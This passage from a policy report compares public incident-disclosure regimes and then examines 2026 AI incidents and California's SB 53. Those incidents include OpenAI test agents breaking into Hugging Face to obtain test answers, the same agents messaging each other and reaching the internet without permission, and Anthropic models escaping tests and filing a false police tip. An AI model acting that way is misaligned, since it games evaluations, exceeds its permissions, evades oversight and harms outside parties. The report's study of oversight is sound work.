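By then, the statistics had been coming out for more than four years and had not led to a law like this. In the next edition, the Optus breach would be one of several hundred counted. The edition would also show that one breach had affected millions of people, but readers would have to infer that it was Optus's.

The company's name was only one possible reason Parliament passed higher penalties. The breach was also enormous and recent, and millions of voters got a message saying that their own data might be in it. An earlier government had already announced higher penalties in 2019 and published a draft bill in 2021, but it did not become law. Similarly, Congress already had a rail safety bill when the trains collided at Chatsworth. The statistics may have helped officials prepare the draft, but they did not lead Parliament to pass it.

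The European Union has a longer record of publishing summaries without company names. Since 2011 telecoms companies have had to report serious outages and security failures to national authorities, which pass summaries on to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA publishes an anonymised annual report on how many incidents there were, what caused them and how many hours of service users lost. Engineers can learn from these reports, for instance, that faulty systems cause far more outages than attackers do.

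It is hard to find an EU law that these reports prompted. The opening reasons given in NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law from 2022, do not appear to rely on ENISA's incident figures, though officials may well have used them while drafting without citing them. The law does require more reporting of this kind, and each country must now send ENISA anonymised, aggregated summaries every three months. ENISA writes mainly for regulators and network operators, so the lack of a political effect is not really a failure.

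The United States plans something similar for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to collect reports of serious incidents and publish anonymised, aggregated findings every quarter. On average, an incident would occur about six weeks before the end of the quarter, compared with six months before the end of the year under an annual schedule. Under either schedule, the time CISA needs to write the summary would add to the delay.

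Nobody yet knows whether quarterly summaries get more attention, because compulsory reporting has not started. In July 2026, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) described a plan to finish the rule that autumn. CISA had already missed a legal deadline of October 2025. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that the rule was still awaiting approval on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

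CISA has improved its form for voluntary reports. Since November, the form has asked for more detail about the type of incident and described attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a framework that security staff already know. Mascellino explains that CISA hopes to recognise trends across incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. Standard terms should also make any public summary more useful, though CISA has not announced whether companies will use this form for compulsory reports.

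### The number of deaths from medical error

A national total that was not broken down by hospital or doctor prompted Congress to act in 1999. That November, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals.

The evidence was older than anything in an NTSB docket. The upper figure came from a study of New York hospital records from 1984, and the lower one from a study of Colorado and Utah in 1992. In New York, 3.7 percent of patients had suffered an injury from their medical care, 13.6 percent of those injuries had led to death, and 58 percent had been preventable. The Institute applied these shares to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997:

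33,600,000 × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

In early December, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to study the recommendations, and congressional committees began hearings within weeks. Congress set aside $50 million in the next full budget for patient safety research. In 2005 it passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which set up a national system for voluntary error reporting.

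The New York researchers had published their findings in 1991 without any comparable reaction, so novelty cannot explain this one. The Institute presented the findings much better. It counted deaths, which need no explanation, and compared them with deaths that people already worried about. Even its lower estimate was higher than the number of Americans who died each year in road accidents, or from breast cancer or AIDS.

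*To Err Is Human* also presented identifiable cases alongside its anonymous headline number. It begins with three patients, including Betsy Lehman, a *Boston Globe* health reporter who died of an overdose during chemotherapy. The press had covered her death in detail years earlier. In Kingdon's terms, the Institute supplied both an indicator and a powerful symbol. Its reputation made the estimate hard to dismiss, and its recommendations set a target of halving errors within five years. Almost every reader also expected to be in a hospital at some point.

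The number had this effect even though it may have been wrong. Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, asked doctors to review the records of patients who had died in hospital. The doctors often disagreed about whether better care would have saved a patient, and many of the patients would have died soon even with better care. Hayward and Hofer concluded that such reviews could greatly overstate the number of deaths caused by errors, but by then the higher figures were part of the political debate.

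The Institute had recommended requiring hospitals to report the worst errors through a nationwide system, alongside a confidential system for lesser errors. Despite the attention, Congress enacted only the confidential part, in a 2005 law that shields those reports from most use in court. So the anonymous total led, after almost six years, to a law that keeps more incident reports secret. The law can reasonably be defended because doctors report voluntarily and have to trust the system. But the episode shows that a published number can draw lawmakers' attention to a problem while the affected industry keeps plenty of influence over the solution.

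### Crash reports with the story blacked out

Releases can also name the company and leave out what happened. A 2021 order from NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some places. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver has to watch the road throughout.

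NHTSA takes nearly the opposite approach to SB 53. It publishes the reports every month with the company's name and the vehicle's make and model. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA told companies in advance that it would publish the rest, apart from personal details.

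Unfortunately, those three items are the most informative. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles that blacked out every written account, but journalists still had the number of crashes. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of driving since Tesla's robotaxi service had started in Austin, Texas. That is one crash for every 57,000 miles, about four times the rate Tesla gives for minor collisions by an average driver.

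In May Tesla released the written accounts of all 17 crashes it had reported by then. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system had not been at fault in most of them, though a few were worrying. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* picked out two in which a remote operator had been driving the car, which raised a question about remote driving that a crash count could not have raised. Tesla's secrecy had probably made its robotaxis look worse for months, because readers had only the number of crashes to judge them by.

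This is a small but useful test of how much detail matters, since Tesla's name was public throughout and the reports came out on the usual schedule. It suggests that an incident count with a company's name attached is enough for a news story, but that a fair story needs more detail. Even with that detail, the comparison with human drivers is unreliable, because people do not report every scrape in a car park.

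Tesla kept blacking out its driver-assistance reports, which are much more numerous. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, counted nearly 4,000 of them, about 85 percent of the industry's total, and found that 99.9 percent of Tesla's lacked the written account. The reports still give the city, month, vehicle and time of day, so Electrek's reporters have been identifying the fatal crashes by looking for a match in the local news and checking that no other crash that month fits.

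They had confirmed nine by October. In Clute, Texas, a 23-year-old man died when his car left the road, and the police thought he might have had a medical emergency. Tesla's report showed that the car had been going 104 miles per hour with driver assistance on. In Batavia, Illinois, a passenger died in a car that was turning left with the system on, and the county prosecutor is reviewing the case. None of this proves that the software caused the deaths. In two of the nine, the Tesla was standing still on a highway when another vehicle hit it from behind, and the missing account might explain why it had stopped.

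In this kind of re-identification, readers know the company and work out the incident, which is the reverse of the kind California has to worry about. A specialist news site took months to identify nine crashes this way, which is slow for a database that is supposed to be public.

### What the crash reports led to

In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allowed the redactions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also wanted companies to report how far their vehicles had driven, how many were on the road, and incidents that didn't involve a crash, such as a vehicle blocking an ambulance. A Reuters investigation had prompted the letter, and its most striking material came from former Tesla employees who had labelled video from the cars. The senators used NHTSA's data mainly to criticize what was missing from it.

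The most important gap in the official data is mileage. Without it nobody can calculate a crash rate, just as nobody can calculate a rate of side effects from the FDA's database. Crash counts under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner complains, so a company with better technology can look more dangerous. Tesla's 85 percent probably reflects both this difference in reporting and how much its customers use the system.

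The Trump administration loosened the rules in 2025, with effect from 16 June.

| | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Driver-assistance crash in which the only trigger is that a vehicle needed towing | Report | No report |
| Minor crashes of automated vehicles | Report all | Report only some, depending on damage and circumstances |
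| Months without a crash | Report that there was nothing to report | No report |

Consumer Reports objected most to the second change, since a car that needs towing has usually had a serious impact. Extending the deadline from one day to five did little harm outside NHTSA, because the public sees the reports monthly. NHTSA explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. The change in which crashes count does affect outsiders, because totals from before and after June 2025 are not comparable. A drop in reported driver-assistance crashes after that date could have been due to either safer cars or looser rules. According to Electrek, Tesla's monthly numbers kept reaching new highs despite the looser rules.

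In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its new form. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency turned down requests for mileage data and described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies. It also promised to consider presenting the data more helpfully, and it plans to turn the order, which would otherwise expire in April 2028, into a permanent regulation. The law firm Crowell (2026) noted that the next month NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a separate proposal to offer companies exemptions from vehicle standards in return for reporting and publishing more.

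The reports have been most useful to NHTSA itself, which says those on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. One recent investigation of an automated system got as far as a recall with little public attention. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA began investigating Avride, whose vehicles had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, some after changing lanes into the path of other cars. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, on 20 August NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles to correct the software. The compulsory reports would be the obvious source for the crashes, but it is not certain that NHTSA found them that way.

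### The regimes compared

| Release | Company named? | Delay | Detail | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory, first edition | Yes | Almost 18 months after the year ended | Amount of each chemical, by plant | Press coverage; average loss of $4.1 million in stock value |
| OSHA press releases | Yes | Usually months after an inspection | One case, with the violations and the fine | Better compliance and fewer injuries at other workplaces |
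| Mine records in financial reports | Yes | None added, as the records were already public | Safety record of each mine | About 11 percent fewer citations and injuries |
| NHTSA crash reports | Yes | Usually one or two months | Single crashes, some without a written account | News stories, a senators' letter, investigations |
| Australian data-breach statistics | No | Months | Totals by cause and industry | No law before the Optus breach |
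| ENISA telecoms summaries | No | Months to more than a year | Totals by cause | No clear effect on law |
| CIRCIA quarterly summaries | No | Up to three months, plus time to write | Aggregated findings | Not yet started |
| *To Err Is Human* | No, though it named some patients | Up to 15 years | One national estimate | Hearings, research money, a law in 2005 |

Nearly all the measured effects come from releases that name companies, partly because those effects are easier to measure. An economist can't find out whether a company's injuries fell after a release without knowing which company it was about. If ENISA's summaries, which don't name companies, had persuaded a dozen phone companies to replace faulty equipment, outsiders couldn't tell.

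The outcomes also differ too much to rank. They include a fall in share prices, a drop in injuries and a new law, and only the law clearly concerns the political agenda. The hazards differ as well. A phone outage would be expected to upset people less than a death in hospital, however the regulator reported the outage.

The two strongest studies, on workplaces and mines, are good evidence for the effect of publicity, but they do not test the effect of naming. In both, the company's name was already on the public record, and the difference was whether somebody brought it to the attention of newspapers or investors. To isolate the effect of the name, a regulator would have to publicise similar incidents to the same extent, naming the company in only some of them, and none of these regulators has done that.

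## How the AI incidents of 2026 became public and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) Over the next four months, California investigated OpenAI, sued it and proposed much stricter rules for AI companies. The public learned of the break-in from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI. SB 53's confidential reports played no visible part in this, and state officials said the break-in fell below the law's threshold for reporting.

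### From the first notice to the full reports

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of the company's systems earlier that week. The company had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

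OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after that announcement. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had been taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, and had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers.

This first account left out a lot. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it the day before. More information came out gradually. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had published an account 23 printed pages long, and OpenAI added short updates to its original post. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff disclosed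 that the agents had been leaving messages for one another.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its own findings. That was 41 days after Hugging Face's first notice, while the NTSB took 196 days to open the docket on UPS flight 2976. In both cases, a quick notice came first, followed by a few updates and then a large body of evidence. The AI investigators could probably work faster because they had records of what the agents wrote and did, and had no wreckage to examine.

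OpenAI had far more control over the outside investigation than UPS or Boeing has over an NTSB investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. One of them, from the safety lab Redwood Research, wrote in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that OpenAI had defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, which covers the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents moving through the company's internal networks until 19 July. It also acknowledges that in late May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

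METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the report noted. This is reassuring about the investigators' findings, but it doesn't cover events outside the agreed dates. The NTSB, by contrast, decides for itself what to investigate.

OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of the three had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken company rules. Even if that is true, the firings may well make employees at the next company under investigation more careful about what they tell outsiders.

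### What California did

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 5 |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | 36 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 41 |
| By 9 September | State officials say the break-in was below SB 53's reporting threshold | 55 |
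| September | Attorney General Rob Bonta opens an investigation | |
| 18 September | Governor Gavin Newsom orders agencies to recommend changes to the law | 64 |
| About 1 October | Bonta serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 77 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 123 |
| 18 November | The state publishes its recommendations | 125 |

OpenAI was the first to ask for a change in the law. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it wanted SB 53 to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. Neither change would by itself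 have made more information about incidents public.

The state's finding that the break-in was not reportable gave critics of SB 53 a concrete example. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

In an order of 18 September, Newsom asked state agencies how to require outside safety evaluators, independent checks of companies' safety plans and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that parts of this came from the bill Newsom had vetoed. The agencies also had to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hacks.

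Bonta could act without an SB 53 report. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the subpoena demanded more details about the security of OpenAI's models and that the lawsuit blamed the break-in on a lack of safeguards. A lawsuit may eventually make more evidence public, since some documents from discovery end up in public filings.

### How much the disclosures explain

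Publicity clearly mattered to what followed. The best evidence is in the state's documents, since the order of events does not show that one caused the next. Newsom's order called for wider reporting of the kind of incident that the companies had just disclosed, and the lawsuit is about the Hugging Face break-in itself. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) said the recommendations came after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments. Officials could hardly have written any of this if the break-in had stayed secret.

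Other events also influenced Newsom. Earlier in September a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, warning that AI could "kill all humans". Former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in development, and several industry leaders endorsed the call. Kuang described the order as a response to growing public alarm, to which all of this contributed.

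The idea of a kill switch was also at least two years old. As at Chatsworth, legislators already had a bill that they had shelved, and the incidents made it much harder to keep putting it off. The break-in probably explains the order's timing and its section on incident reporting better than it explains the rest.

It is harder to say which disclosure mattered most. By 21 July the public knew that OpenAI had lost control of its models and that the models had attacked another company. Kuang's account of the order doesn't seem to depend on any facts that came out only in August. METR's work might have influenced the request for outside evaluators, but that is a guess. The long reports may have been more useful to Bonta's lawyers, who needed to know what OpenAI had done wrong.

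OpenAI might also have said less, or said it later, if the victim, Hugging Face, had kept quiet. Hugging Face had already published its notice and gone to the police by the time OpenAI came forward, so silence would have been risky. Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence that companies sometimes volunteer bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched that many transcripts of its models' work and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests. Someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. Without the search, outsiders might never have traced the resulting attacks to Anthropic.

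If the Hugging Face break-in had met SB 53's threshold, OpenAI would have had to report it to Cal OES by early August. The public would have received an anonymous entry on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, 164 days after OpenAI actually named itself. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says mandatory reporting is needed to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, but in the biggest incident of the law's first year, both got that information from sources other than a mandatory report.

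This doesn't isolate the effect of naming the company, because the July disclosure was also fast, detailed and about something that had not happened before on this scale. An anonymous notice on 16 July had already made news, and a prompt notice with a clear description might have worked nearly as well even if OpenAI had never come forward. Within a few days, though, people would have been guessing which company it was, and few companies had models that could have done it.

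### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's report of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), more closely resembles the kind of summary California will publish. It grouped several cases into four categories, left out the affected organisations' names and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Some of the cases involved government websites. Anthropic said the organisations had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It had notified the agencies and briefed the White House, and it described the real-world impact as minimal.

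One of the categories was submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have, and it included a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a killing. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on 18 July through a police website about unsolved murders, while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Few readers would have worried much about the category's description alone.

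The police identified the case themselves. Anthropic had not yet published its planned report when CBS News covered the case in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic actually told them 81 days after the tip, on 7 October. The delay became a large part of the coverage, as in Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026).

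The tip did little practical harm, since the police system had marked it as spam. It received coverage much more because of its subject than because of that harm. Anyone could picture a detective or a bereaved family reading it, which fits Kingdon's idea of a powerful symbol. Anthropic's category for the same event does not bring such a scene to mind.

The Philadelphia case is weak evidence for the plausible idea that a late summary can draw attention if it keeps one recognisable case. The police statement reached the press before the summary did, so the case might have received just as much coverage if Anthropic had never written a report.

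Cases in which the affected organizations were not named also made news. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, was about agencies that Anthropic had declined to identify. Readers could find this alarming without knowing which agencies were involved, as long as the company was named. California's report won't name the company, so it will give journalists less to work with than Anthropic's did.

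There is little sign that the October report changed policy. California's investigation and Newsom's order were already under way, and the November announcement referred to models escaping from tests, which is not what happened in Philadelphia. The most visible result was that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could have done without telling anyone.

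Cal OES can remove the names of companies and victims from its annual report, but victims can still speak publicly, as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police both did. If a victim speaks first, the state's report will look late and evasive by comparison, and people may ask why the state kept quiet.

### What GovAI and the state would change

On the day of Newsom's order, the AI governance research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief on the weaknesses of existing incident rules. It observed that the public had learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators. Because several jurisdictions already required incident reports, GovAI took this as a sign of serious gaps. OpenAI did notify the European Union about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules did not require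 an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

GovAI made seven recommendations:

- require reports of near misses
- include incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of the most serious cases
- make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it
- specify what data developers must preserve
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
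- make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share lessons across the industry

OpenAI's team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the company's leaders did not understand the significance of those messages when they dealt with a related failure in early July, and a firm cannot report a near miss it hasn't recognised. Standard descriptions of near misses from other companies might have helped OpenAI's staff recognise this one before the break-in. METR made a related proposal after the break-in was disclosed. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' work.

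Making agents traceable would have helped even more in the first few days. Hugging Face did not know for five days whose agents had attacked it, and found out only because OpenAI happened to be investigating its own systems.

None of the seven recommendations is to publish incident reports. Sharing lessons "across industry" would help other developers but could be done entirely in private. An outside investigation would make it easier to publish a reliable account later, as the NTSB does, but someone would still have to decide to publish it.

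Judging by the Governor's announcement, the state's recommendations of 18 November also leave out publishing individual incidents, naming the companies involved and changing the annual report. The announcement calls for more incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, baseline safety standards and a power to order an immediate shutdown. It also calls for more transparency about AI systems that design their own successors, and a power to cap this practice.

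If the Legislature widened the definition and changed nothing else, the annual report would improve somewhat. With twenty-four incidents a year instead of four, the chance that a category holds fewer than three incidents would fall from 92 percent to about 6 percent. Cal OES could then publish most of its table without exposing anyone, and year-to-year changes would be more informative.

A wider definition would need a clear rule for counting incidents. By 30 September, OpenAI had sent notices about its models' misbehaviour to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball. In its November announcement, California referred to dozens of incidents across the industry. The Hugging Face break-in also involved four accounts on four other services, so it could count as one incident or five. That choice could easily double an annual total. The NTSB had the same problem with its 15,214 close encounters.

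Legislators may take this up soon. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The first annual report is due on January 1. If it shows no critical safety incidents for 2026, supporters of a wider definition will be able to cite it as good evidence, because everyone in the debate will know about the Hugging Face incident. Such a report would ordinarily have no influence, but it might have some when people are already arguing about the law that required it.

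### The case for confidential channels

The companies also told many people privately, and some of these disclosures were more useful than publication. OpenAI told a software maker about flaws that OpenAI's models had found in its product, which gave the maker a chance to fix them before attackers learned the details.

Two months before the break-in, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that managing these risks depends on getting timely, usable information "to the right sets of actors". The 100 organisations that OpenAI notified could at least check their own servers, which newspaper readers could not do.

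The candour argument for confidentiality is stronger for AI companies than it was for device makers. The FDA can compare a manufacturer's reports with those from hospitals, but often only the AI company has the logs. When a company searches hundreds of millions of transcripts for its own mistakes, no law requires it to be thorough. OpenAI admitted responsibility in July, and California sued it in November. The suit concerns OpenAI's safeguards, not its honesty, but another company's lawyers might still advise it to search less carefully. GovAI has proposed protecting early, candid reports to address this problem.

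However, most of these arguments support keeping particular details secret for a while, not hiding the developer's name. Anthropic named itself and withheld the victims' names and the technical details, and its readers still got a fair idea of what had gone wrong. Private notice isn't always quick either, as the Philadelphia police found. Under a confidential system, only the officials and companies who already knew that SB 53 had not covered the break-in would have decided whether the law was too narrow.

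Governments are also setting up confidential channels with each other. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the US announced a channel for AI incidents. The agreement came within weeks of the reports on Hugging Face, but it is not clear whether any of the summer's incidents came up in the talks or whether either country has used the channel.

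Such a channel could be valuable even if the public never hears about it. Hugging Face did not know for five days who had attacked it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its officials might have spent those days assuming the American government was responsible, and a private message from Washington could have prevented a dangerous mistake.
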